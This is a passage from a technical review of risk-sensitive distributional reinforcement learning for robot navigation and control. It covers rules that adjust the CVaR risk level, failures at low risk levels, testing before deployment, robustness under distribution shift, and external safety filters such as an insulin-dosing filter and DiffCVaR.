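For the navigation task, Groom and colleagues also trained a policy with CVaR at levels β from 0.01 to 1. Its performance collapsed below β = 0.05. They suspect that the critic's estimates are too noisy at these levels. The critic has 200 quantiles, so the CVaR estimate depends on ten of them at β = 0.05 and only two at β = 0.01. Too little training at low levels may also have contributed, since training drew levels uniformly and only about 4% were below 0.05. On the picking task, they could not get a CVaR policy to train at all.

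### Rules that set the level automatically

A program could lower β in dangerous places and raise it elsewhere, but it needs a signal of danger.

#### The spread of bad outcomes

Liu, Van Kampen and De Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, take the signal from the critic itself. Their method, ART-IQN, flies a palm-sized drone that senses obstacles with four laser rangefinders. They trained an IQN network with a random β between 0 and 1 in each episode. In flight, the program calculates how far the bad outcomes of the chosen action lie below the median:

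spread = average of (Z_τ − median)² over the quantiles below the median

For the narrow passage, crashes make up a fifth of the lower half of the distribution and lie 20 points below the median, so the spread is 0.2 × 20² = 80. The spread for the detour is 0.

The program keeps two weights, w₁ and w₂. When the spread increases, it lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by half the increase, and when the spread decreases, it does the reverse. The level is

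β = 0.1 + 0.9 × e^w₁ / (e^w₁ + e^w₂)

The successive changes sum to the current spread minus the starting spread, so β depends only on that difference. If the weights start equal, β starts at 0.55. It drops to 0.21 once the spread has risen by 2, and is almost at its minimum of 0.1 after a rise of 10. A drone that takes off in a cluttered corner therefore uses the spread there as its baseline. The rule is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward quadruples the spread.

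Liu and colleagues report that adapting the risk level balanced speed and safety better than fixed neutral or cautious levels, both in simulation and in real flights. With only two obstacles, every agent did well. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review, describes fast flight in open space and conservative flight in clutter. The main weakness is that the signal that sets the risk level comes from the same critic that scores the actions. Prasad's audit refuted most of the large risk trade-offs that such critics predicted in small games. An error of that kind would distort both the risk level and the choice of action.

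#### Distance to obstacles

Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use a signal that does not depend on the critic. Their simulated boat detects obstacles up to 10 m away with a laser scanner, and its level is

β = distance to the nearest obstacle ÷ 10 m, with a maximum of 1

The boat is therefore risk-neutral in open water and acts at β = 0.25 when an obstacle is 2.5 m away. It cannot detect whirlpools, so they don't affect the risk level. Lin and colleagues trained an IQN risk-neutrally and applied the risk levels only after training. They tested each level on 500 random layouts with 6 obstacles and 4 whirlpools (easy) and 500 with 10 obstacles and 8 whirlpools (hard). "Other failures" are collisions and timeouts.

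| Level | Easy: success | Easy: left the area | Easy: other failures | Hard: success | Hard: left the area | Hard: other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| β = 0.75 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| β = 0.5 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| β = 0.25 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| Distance rule | 95% | 1% | 4% | 81% | 4% | 15% |

In the hard layouts, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 nearly halved failures other than leaving the test area, but the boat left the area in 29% of runs. Training episodes ended only with a collision, arrival at the goal or a time limit, so the boat had never learned that leaving the area was a failure. A cautious agent treated the open water outside the boundary as a good place to avoid obstacles. The distance rule largely avoided this problem. Its five-point advantage over β = 1 in the hard layouts is about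 twice its standard error, and the rule made almost no difference in the easy layouts.

#### Novelty

The distance to an obstacle gives no indication of whether the agent has met a similar situation before. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, therefore base the level on novelty. Their method, ARA, adds two networks. One has fixed random weights and converts each state into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers in the states the agent visits, so its error is small in familiar states and large in new ones. ARA divides this error by its running average to get u, and sets

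β = e^(−u)

The level is 0.90 when the error is a tenth of its average, 0.37 at the average and 0.14 at twice the average.

To show that no fixed risk level is right everywhere, Schubert and colleagues used a grid world in which wind can turn the agent towards lava. The best level was 0.5 in a strong south wind, 0.1 in a light north wind and 0.9 in a light east wind. But they tested each level on only 100 episodes. In the north wind, failure rates ranged from 22% to 33% across the ten levels. If all ten had the same true failure rate, the measured rates would typically spread by about 14 percentage points by chance, so the north wind result is not evidence that the best level changes.

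Experiments with quantile DSAC gave stronger evidence for ARA. On a course for a two-legged walker, the agent with ARA eventually fell about a quarter as often as the risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as agents with fixed cautious levels. It earned a slightly lower return than the agents at β = 0.5 and 0.75. On a four-legged robot whose mass and friction changed between episodes, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of any other agent. On a one-legged hopper, ARA only matched the best fixed level.

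These results concern training rather than deployment, because ARA changes only how the actor is updated and has no effect on a trained actor that enters a new environment. An actor that takes β as an input could instead receive e^(−u) at every step. Caution can also sustain itself during training. In some runs on the four-legged robot with fixed dynamics, the risk level stayed low and the agent explored too little to become familiar with new states.

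*DRL-ORA* (2023) also argues against keeping one risk level throughout learning, because the amount of risk differs between stages. *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) proposes risk-adaptive training for a four-legged robot that walks on its hind legs. Groom and colleagues mention ARC, an adaptive method that Wu, Cheng and colleagues presented in 2025, as an application of risk-aware learning to humanoid walking.

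#### Observed returns

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, let the robot find the best level by trial and error. They train a separate policy for each level, which maximizes the mean return while keeping its CVaR above a threshold. Choosing among the policies is then a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. The robot runs one policy for a short stretch, records the total reward, and updates a score for every policy:

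score = m + √(2vL/n) + 3RL/n

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the policy's rewards so far, n is the number of stretches it has run, R is the range of possible rewards, and L grows slowly with the total number of stretches. The robot then runs the policy with the highest score. The last two terms are large for policies with few trials, so the robot tries every policy before settling on one.

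In simulation, no risk level was best in every condition. The policy trained at β = 0.05 earned nearly twice the mean return of ordinary PPO when the robot's commands arrived late, but ordinary PPO did best on a slope.

On a real Unitree Go2 robot, the program chose among three policies, trained at β = 0.05, at β = 0.25 and with ordinary PPO. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO on flat ground and β = 0.25 on a ramp. In separate tests on the ramp, the β = 0.25 policy had succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 55% for β = 0.05 and 30% for PPO. On artificial grass with hidden cones, the program dropped the β = 0.05 policy, even though it had succeeded in 85% of trials there, against 60% and 55% for the other two. That policy had kept the robot upright more often but earned less reward per second.

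Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their rule ignores the risk of execution and does not favour safer policies with lower rewards. Maximizing average reward is a risk-neutral goal, so it can cancel the caution the levels are meant to provide. In the passage example, the program would settle on a policy that takes the passage, despite the crashes. To compare the policies, the robot also has to try the riskier ones and take the falls they cause.

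### Worst-case weights and the collapse at β = 0.25

The worst-case rule of PAIQN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from 64 quantiles Z_k for each action. The program finds the weights w_k that make their weighted average as low as possible, subject to

Σ w_k log(64 w_k) ≤ ρ

The left side measures how far the weights are from uniform and is zero when each weight is 1/64. The solution has the form

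w_k ∝ e^(−λZ_k)

so lower returns get larger weights. The program raises λ until the weights reach the limit ρ, and the agent takes the action with the best worst-case average. The calculation adds about 12 milliseconds per decision.

For small ρ, the score is roughly the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.005 for their boat by testing on separate layouts, so the rule subtracts about a tenth of a standard deviation. The passage, which has a mean of 8, would score 7.4.

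Zhang and colleagues adapted Lin and colleagues' boat simulation and compared several rules for acting, including the distance rule and ART-IQN's spread rule. The table gives success rates over 150 layouts.

| Rule when acting | Easy: IQN | Easy: PAIQN | Hard: IQN | Hard: PAIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 92.7% | 96.0% | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| β = 0.75 | 92.0% | 96.7% | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| β = 0.5 | 54.7% | 94.7% | 43.3% | 82.7% |
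| β = 0.25 | 30.7% | 8.7% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Distance rule | 92.7% | 96.7% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Spread rule | 89.3% | 96.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| Worst-case weights | not tested | 97.3% | not tested | 86.7% |

Most of PAIQN's improvement in the hard layouts came from its training, which raised success at β = 1 from 73.3% to 82.7%. The worst-case weights added another four points, about one standard error. Neither automatic rule clearly beat acting at β = 1. The spread rule did worse in the hard layouts, possibly because Liu and colleagues designed it for a drone task whose rewards for reaching the goal and for colliding are half the size of those in Lin and colleagues' task.

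The collapse at β = 0.25 is much larger than any of these differences. In the easy layouts, 88% of PAIQN's runs at this level ended with the boat colliding or leaving the area. Zhang and colleagues count these two outcomes together.

Neither network was trained to act this cautiously. IQN's training was risk-neutral. PAIQN's random weights vary a lot at first, but the size of the variation is roughly 5,000 divided by the number of training steps, so it falls to 0.1 by step 50,000. If training lasted 3 million steps, as in Lin and colleagues' version, the boat was still choosing most of its actions at random at that point, and its risk preferences had almost stopped varying by the time the network chose most actions.

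Lack of training at β = 0.25 can't be the whole explanation, though. Lin and colleagues' network was also trained only risk-neutrally, yet it succeeded in 87% of easy runs at β = 0.25. At the neutral setting, β = 1, the two IQN networks had similar success rates of 94% and 92.7%. Testing them only at that setting would not have revealed that one of them was useless at β = 0.25.

Noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles could explain such a difference, since false risk predictions also varied greatly between training runs in Prasad's audit. But noise near obstacles should also have harmed the distance rule, which sets β to 0.25 or lower when an obstacle is within 2.5 m. That rule did not reduce IQN's success. Either the boat seldom came that close, or the harm comes from being cautious all the time.

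Constant caution may keep the boat among the whirlpools longer, giving the currents more time to carry it into an obstacle. PAIQN's successful easy runs took 146 seconds at β = 0.25, compared with 34 seconds at β = 1. Judging by the energy figures, which add up the size of the boat's control actions, the cautious boat steered and accelerated about a seventh as much per second. The extra time alone would not explain how often it failed. If the danger per second had been the same as at β = 1, runs of 146 seconds would have failed only about 16% of the time. The cautious boat must also have been in more danger at each moment, because of where it went or how it steered.

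The rewards may also have contributed. In Lin and colleagues' version, the agent loses 1 point per step and 50 points for a collision. With γ at 0.99, the total penalty for more than about 70 steps without progress is larger than the penalty for crashing immediately. An agent that considers only its worst outcomes, in which it may never reach the goal, could therefore rate a quick crash as the smaller loss. Lowering β would then encourage collisions, even with a perfectly accurate critic.

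In Zhang and colleagues' indoor task, adapted from Liu and colleagues' drone task, the IQN baseline instead trained with a different β in each episode. Its best fixed level was β = 0.5, with 70.2% success and 6.2% collisions. PAIQN, whose training ends close to risk-neutral, did best at β = 1, with 84.0% success and 7.5% collisions. These results fit the idea that a network works best near the risk levels it trained on. However, Zhang and colleagues report only the best fixed level for this task, so it is unclear whether varied training made β = 0.25 usable.

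At these settings, PAIQN did better than IQN indoors because it reached the goal more often, not because it avoided more collisions. About 24% of IQN's runs neither collided nor reached the goal, compared with 8.5% of PAIQN's. The spread rule gave IQN 68.7% success and 6.0% collisions, no real improvement on a fixed β of 0.5. The worst-case rule gave PAIQN 84.3% success, almost the same as β = 1. This is unsurprising because Zhang and colleagues set ρ to 0.0001 for this task, which raises the weight of a crash with a 10% chance to only about 10.4%.

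### Testing a setting before deployment

A deployer who wants to run a robot at β = 0.25 has to test that level on the exact network the robot will use. Good results at β = 1, or at β = 0.25 with a network from another training run of the same algorithm, don't guarantee that the robot will perform well. If the user can change β during a job, the tests should include such changes, because most training keeps β fixed for a whole episode.

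Testers should count collisions, timeouts, refusals and departures from the working area separately. Lin and colleagues' boat was least likely to reach its goal at β = 0.25, although it had the fewest failures of other kinds. Zhang and colleagues added collisions and departures together, so their results don't show which of the two a lower risk level causes. Testers should also record collisions per hour as well as per trip, since a slower robot spends longer among hazards. To find out whether the risk level improves the worst outcomes, they can average the return over the worst share of episodes, as Groom and colleagues did.

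Reliably detecting a drop in the collision rate from 10% to 5% takes more than 400 runs at each risk level. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a collision. The real ANYmal made seven or eight attempts per setting on each step, so most of this testing has to happen in simulation.

Testers should compare an automatic rule with the best fixed level, chosen on separate layouts so that the comparison is fair. They should also record the levels the rule selects, to check that β falls before dangerous moments and not after them. The rule should never set β below the lowest level that passed the tests. ART-IQN has a minimum β of 0.1, but Lin and colleagues' distance rule has no minimum. At 30 cm from an obstacle, it sets β to 0.03, within the range where Groom and colleagues' CVaR policy collapsed.

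## Safety in scenarios outside the training data

Tests before deployment cover only the conditions that the tester thought to simulate. A deployed robot may encounter a more slippery floor, a dirty sensor or a new glass door. A user might lower β in the hope that a more cautious robot will cope better with such changes. A theorem about CVaR supports this idea under fairly strict assumptions, but few experiments have tested whether caution helps in practice.

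### Kinds of shift

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) trace every distribution shift to one or more of five components: where episodes start, what the agent observes, how the policy's choices become actions, how the environment responds, and how it assigns rewards. In their experiments and in the published benchmarks they reviewed, the ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best in every case. A method's good results under one kind of shift are therefore weak evidence that it will do well under another.

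A new layout from the same generator is hardly a shift from the training data. RC-DSAC's test in 50 unseen layouts checked that the robot had not just memorized its training layouts, but the kinds of obstacle and the robot's response to commands did not change. Zhang and colleagues also tested their boat and drone in newly generated layouts, and leave trials on physical robots to future work.

Changed dynamics or sensors are a harder test, because familiar events happen with different probabilities or a familiar scene produces different readings. A hazard that never occurred in training is the hardest test. Moving from a simulator to a real robot changes several components at once, so the office runs of Choi and colleagues and the step-climbing trials of Schneider and colleagues both involved a shift from training conditions.

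### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

CVaR at level β equals the lowest mean return that could result if an adversary multiplied the probability of each outcome by up to 1/β:

CVaR_β(Z) = min E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/β and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is the multiplier for each outcome, and the condition E[ξ] = 1 keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1.

At β = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the narrow passage's crash probability, from 0.1 to 0.2. The mean return is then 6, which equals the passage's CVaR. An agent that maximizes CVaR at β = 0.5 therefore also maximizes its worst-case mean return across environments where no outcome is more than twice as likely as in training, and the designer doesn't have to list what might change. This is the best argument for expecting a low β to help outside the training conditions.

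If the real crash probability is 0.15, the passage's true mean is 7, so the score of 6 is cautious. If it is 0.3, the true mean is 4, so the score is too high. A robot at β = 0.6 would then still drive through the passage, which it scores at 6.67, even though the detour's return of 6 is better.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the mean return after the shift. A user who also cares about the worst outcomes after the shift has to divide the risk level by the size of the shift. For example, the passage's CVaR at β = 0.5 is 2 once the crash probability has doubled, and the user has to set β = 0.25 to get the same value from the original probabilities. The single parameter β therefore has to account for both ordinary bad luck and possible errors in the probabilities.

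*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow et al., 2015), which introduced the running level, extends the theorem to sequences of decisions. The adversary can multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, but the product of these factors along any path must not exceed 1/β. At β = 0.5, an adversary using the same factor at each of 100 steps could raise a probability by at most about 0.7% per step.

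Rigter's thesis contrasts this approach with robust methods, which start from a set of plausible environments and maximize the mean return in the worst one. Rigter points out that robust methods need no probabilities for the environments, but can lower performance in almost every environment to improve it in a very unlikely one. They also average over chance within each environment, which suits a policy that runs many times. With CVaR, β and the training distribution determine the set of environments, so the designer can't choose to protect against slippery floors in particular.

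### When the protection fails

#### The critic is wrong about the training conditions

The theorem multiplies the true training probabilities, but the agent has only the critic's estimates. If the critic puts the crash probability in the passage at 0.02 instead of 0.1, then β = 0.5 covers crash probabilities only up to 0.04, less than half the rate in training. The errors multiply, so the user would need β = 0.1 to cover a fivefold underestimate followed by a twofold shift. If the critic was trained without any crashes and estimates their probability at zero, no value of β helps.

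#### The policy does not maximize static CVaR

The 2015 theorem concerns static CVaR, measured once over the whole episode, whereas RC-DSAC reapplies β at every decision. RC-DSAC's critic evaluates the policy that the robot follows, so an accurate score at the start of an episode is still a lower limit on that policy's mean soft return (which includes the entropy bonus) after a shift within the bound. But another policy may have a higher limit. In the earlier two-stage example at β = 0.5, an agent that reapplies β takes the certain 4, while the best static plan gambles. If the shift made the branch with the choice certain, the agent that reapplies β would average 4 and the static plan would average 6.

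Static CVaR is less suitable than dynamic CVaR for some shifts. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps per trip, with a 1% chance of slipping at each, and loses one point per slip. It slips once per trip on average, and static CVaR at β = 0.5 allows for 1.73 slips. If a more slippery floor doubles the chance of slipping at every step, the average rises to 2, so static CVaR is too optimistic. It allows no trip to become more than twice as likely, but trips with five slips become about 12 times as likely. Dynamic CVaR gives the adversary a new budget at each step, so at β = 0.5 it allows for exactly 2 slips.

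The protection that static CVaR gives depends partly on whether the agent can slip more than once in a trip. If the first slip ended the trip, doubling the probability of a slip at every step would at most double the probability of any outcome, and static CVaR at β = 0.5 would cover the change.

#### The shift exceeds the bound

A user who sets β = 0.1 is protected against a tenfold increase in the probability of a bad outcome, but the probability of a rare event can increase by much more. If a crash happened on one trip in a thousand in training and happens on one in twenty at the new site, its probability has increased 50-fold, and covering that increase would require β = 0.02. Groom and colleagues' CVaR policy for navigation collapsed below β = 0.05, so an agent may no longer work at the β that the theorem requires.

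Nobody knows the factor in advance, either. A deployer can estimate it for easily measured changes, such as a shift in the number of pedestrians per hour, but not for changes nobody has noticed.

#### The new outcome had no probability before

CVaR multiplies an outcome's probability by at most 1/β, so it can't protect against an outcome that had zero probability in training. Lowering β can even lead to more crashes. In training, the detour always returned 6, so its CVaR is 6 at every β. Suppose a new glass door on the detour, which the robot's sensors can't detect, causes a crash on 30% of trips. The detour's mean return is now 1.2, while the passage's is still 8. A risk-neutral robot keeps using the passage and crashes on 10% of trips, while a robot at β = 0.25 takes the detour and crashes on 30%.

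This condition also excludes some small changes. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly heavier robot reaches positions and speeds that were impossible from the same state and action in training. The effect may well be harmless, but the theorem doesn't prove that. The theorem would cover such changes if the robot's weight were varied during training.

A changed sensor is another difficult case because it alters the robot's behaviour as well as its observations. If a dirty lens hides an obstacle, the robot may accelerate where it would almost always have braked. The probability of accelerating in that situation may rise, for example, from 0.001 to nearly 1, a factor of almost 1,000.

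Giving unfamiliar environments some probability from the start can reduce this problem. Rigter proposes a method that keeps a belief about which environment the agent is in, updates it with experience, and maximizes the CVaR of the return over both uncertainty about the environment and randomness within it. The method still can't account for an environment to which the initial belief assigns no probability.

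### Risk-averse agents under shift

#### Items in new places

Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained an agent to collect items on a grid of 25 cells and deliver them to a fixed target. The reward is −1 for each move and 15 for each delivery, and an item disappears after ten steps. During training, items appeared according to one map of probabilities. They then tested the agent on that map and eleven others.

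Their agent does not learn a return distribution. It is a version of soft actor-critic that maximizes the entropic risk measure,

score = −(1/κ) log E[e^(−κR)]

where R is the return and κ sets the degree of caution. (Enders and colleagues write this setting as a negative β.) For small κ, the score is roughly the mean minus κ/2 times the variance. This measure also has a robust reading. The adversary may change the probabilities by any factor but pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change, and impossible outcomes remain impossible.

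Enders and colleagues compared each agent with a simple rule that always goes for the most profitable item. They expressed each agent's advantage over this rule as a share of the advantage that ordinary soft actor-critic has over it when trained on the new map.

| Training method | Share of the achievable gain under shift |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral soft actor-critic | 20% |
| Risk-averse soft actor-critic, best setting (κ = 2) | 53% |
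| Risk-neutral, entropy bonus kept until the end of training | 60% |
| Risk-neutral, at least 40% of items in random places | about 60–80% |

Caution more than doubled the gain that remained after the shift, but two simpler remedies, random item placement and an entropy bonus, did at least as well. Placing some items at random during training worked best, although it requires a simulator that the designer can change. Soft actor-critic already includes an entropy bonus, which may therefore account for some of the robustness of an agent like RC-DSAC. The risk-averse agent's one clear advantage was that it also beat the risk-neutral agent on the original map, where a permanent entropy bonus made performance worse. Increasing caution beyond κ = 2 reduced the gain under shift, and at extreme settings the agent no longer learned a good policy.

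These results are weaker evidence for risk aversion than they seem, because the implementation differs from the exact objective. The exact objective averages over possible next states inside the logarithm. Enders and colleagues used only the one next state stored in the replay buffer, so the squared-error loss averages over next states in a risk-neutral way. Only the average over the agent's next action stays inside the logarithm. The trained agent is therefore averse to randomness in its own actions, but not to randomness in where the items appear. The experiment also measured profit, in a task that contains no accidents.

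#### An aircraft near stall

In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) used quantile DSAC to control the pitch and roll of a simulated Cessna Citation II. They trained ten risk-neutral agents and ten with Wang's measure at −0.5, which treats a 10% chance as if it were 22%. Training episodes lasted 30 seconds and had random targets for pitch and roll.

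The test was a long climb towards a stall, a condition that the agents had hardly explored. After 60 seconds, the target pitch rose to 45 degrees, which the aircraft can't reach without stalling. The risk-neutral controller deflected the elevator further, and the aircraft began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse controller kept the angle of attack at 10 degrees and climbed steadily, but with a larger error in pitch. It avoided the stall even though the reward penalizes only deviations from the targets.

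This is the most direct example of quantile DSAC behaving more safely in unfamiliar conditions, but it covers only one manoeuvre at one level of caution. The explanation is also uncertain. Seres and colleagues conclude that risk-averse agents avoid both randomness and unexplored situations, but the spread of a single critic's predicted returns is not a reliable sign of unfamiliarity. The aircraft's response depends on airspeed and altitude, which the controller doesn't receive. The critic may therefore have learned in training that steep climbs have variable results, in which case the controller was avoiding a familiar risk.

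#### Disturbed actions and changed bodies

An obvious way to test cautious robots is to have their motors carry out commands inexactly. Enders and colleagues mention one earlier experiment of this kind, which disturbed the actions of simulated robots controlled by a mean-variance version of TD3, an actor-critic method. They also mention a risk-averse actor-critic that did better than its risk-neutral counterpart when the length of the pole in a balancing task changed. Neither example involves a policy with an adjustable level of caution.

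Few papers, even from 2025 and 2026, test risk-conditioned policies in conditions deliberately changed from those in training. The closest test is Zeng and Dixit's study of four-legged robots, but they trained a separate policy for each risk level. All the policies learned on flat ground, with random variation in the joints and noise in the sensors. Zeng and Dixit then tested them in eight new simulated settings with changed dynamics, unexpected contacts, sensor noise or different terrain. They report that their risk-aware policy had nearly twice the mean and tail performance of the baselines in these settings.

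Caution can help a great deal after a shift, but the right level depends on the new environment. Zeng and Dixit warn that any level chosen in advance is likely to make the robot either too bold or too cautious.

Other methods train directly for robustness. *DR-SAC* (2025) trains soft actor-critic against unfavourable changes in the dynamics. In one test, its average reward was over 40% higher than that of ordinary soft actor-critic when a mass changed by 120%. It also did better when the agent's actions were sometimes random. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a generative model to produce difficult but plausible training episodes. Under changes in mass, friction and gravity, this method beat its rivals, including a version of PPO with a CVaR constraint, in most environments. CVaR is one of several ways to prepare for changed dynamics, and it is not clearly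 the best.

### Safeguards outside the policy

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and check its actions. This requires predicting what each action will do, but it doesn't depend on a critic's quantiles.

#### A filter for insulin doses

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether agents that are safe in training stay safe in new conditions. It covers eight algorithms that learn to respect a safety limit during training. The agents recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. None of the algorithms is distributional or has an adjustable risk level.

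The researchers trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others whose bodies respond differently to insulin and food. The targets were to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and an index of clinical risk below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients, but none did for the unseen patients. For those seven, the time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

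Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that uses a learned model to forecast the patient's glucose over the next two hours. The model makes a forecast for each combination of the policy's most likely insulin doses and the possible meals. The filter makes a dose less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If the patient's current glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the filter blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates regardless of the forecast. The model adjusts to each patient by reweighting a set of typical responses to fit that person's recent data.

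The table counts the algorithms that met both targets, based on the published averages for each type of diabetes.

| Patients | Met both targets without the filter | With the filter | Change in time in range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | −0.2 to +8.1 |
| Type 2 with a pump | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | +2.0 to +14.2 |
| Type 2 without a pump | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | +0.7 to +11.8 |

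The filter clearly helped, but it helped patients without a pump least, and in that group it also made glucose levels more variable for three of the algorithms. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made results worse, because large corrections caused low glucose, which led to extra meals and another rise in glucose.

Kwon and colleagues prove a safety guarantee that depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If there is a 95% probability that the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high, a dose with a forecast above 80 mg/dL has at least a 95% probability of keeping the real glucose above 70 mg/dL. In practice, the filter makes dangerous doses less likely but doesn't forbid them, so the guarantee applies only to the doses it clears. Unannounced meals or acute stress can also make the forecasts wrong.

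Part of the filter's advantage comes from using recent data to adapt its model to the new patient, while the policy's weights stay fixed. Lowering β in a trained policy would not add this information.

#### A safety constraint with a changing risk level

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, apply CVaR to the motion of obstacles instead of the return. Their simulated robot crosses a square of 12 by 12 metres among 20 moving obstacles that don't make way for it. For each obstacle, the method calculates

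h = (distance to the obstacle)² − (sum of the two radii)²

which is positive as long as the two don't touch. The robot is safe if the rate of change of h, plus a constant times h, never falls below zero. This lets it approach an obstacle, but more and more slowly as the gap closes.

The obstacle's next movement is uncertain, so the method requires the CVaR of this quantity to be at least zero. It describes the movement as a mixture of three normal distributions, one for going straight on and two for swerving. For each of them, the constraint is

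mean − c × standard deviation ≥ 0

where c is 0.80 at β = 0.5 and 1.75 at β = 0.1. The actor proposes a speed and a turning rate, and also sets a risk level and an extra safety margin for each obstacle. An optimization step then finds the permitted action closest to the proposal. Because training passes through this step, the actor learns when to be cautious.

Wang and colleagues tested each method on 500 episodes per condition, and two of the conditions did not occur in training. The table shows the success rates.

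| Method | 20 obstacles, as in training | 30 obstacles | 20 larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 88.2% | 95.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning with a filter added afterwards | 65.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| CVaR constraint with a fixed level, no learning | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.2% |

DiffCVaR's performance declined far less than that of the other methods as the number of obstacles grew, although its collision rate still rose from 2.6% to 7.8%. With 30 obstacles, its successful trips took 16 seconds, compared with 6 for plain reinforcement learning.

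The comparison exaggerates the effect of the constraint, because DiffCVaR also represents the crowd with a better network. With that network but no constraint, the robot succeeded in 80.4% of episodes with 20 obstacles. The constraint and its adjustable settings therefore account for the last 17 percentage points of DiffCVaR's success rate. Keeping the risk allocation fixed reduced success to 92.0%, and keeping the safety margin fixed reduced it to 85.4%, so adapting the margin mattered more than adapting the risk. There is no such breakdown for the two new conditions.

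The formal guarantee is too weak to explain the results. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability of a collision-free trip, but this limit shrinks with every step. They allowed a total risk of 0.5 per step, and an average trip among 20 obstacles takes about 69 steps. Even the tighter form of the limit is then below one in a million. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of a safe trip would require a total risk of about 0.002 per step or less. The robot also accounts for only the three nearest obstacles and may relax the constraint when no action satisfies it.

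Both new conditions suited the method. The formula for h includes each obstacle's size, so the constraint adjusted to larger obstacles without further training. The simulator also gave the method the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements, even in the new conditions. Obstacles that moved unexpectedly or that the sensors missed would be a harder test.

The insulin filter has the same weakness, since both safeguards rely on a model that may be wrong in new conditions. A limit on disagreement within an ensemble responds directly to unfamiliar conditions. Hoel and colleagues used one to stop their simulated truck for unusually fast cars. A deployer could combine such a limit with either safeguard and switch to a backup policy when the ensemble's predictions of an action's outcome differ too much.
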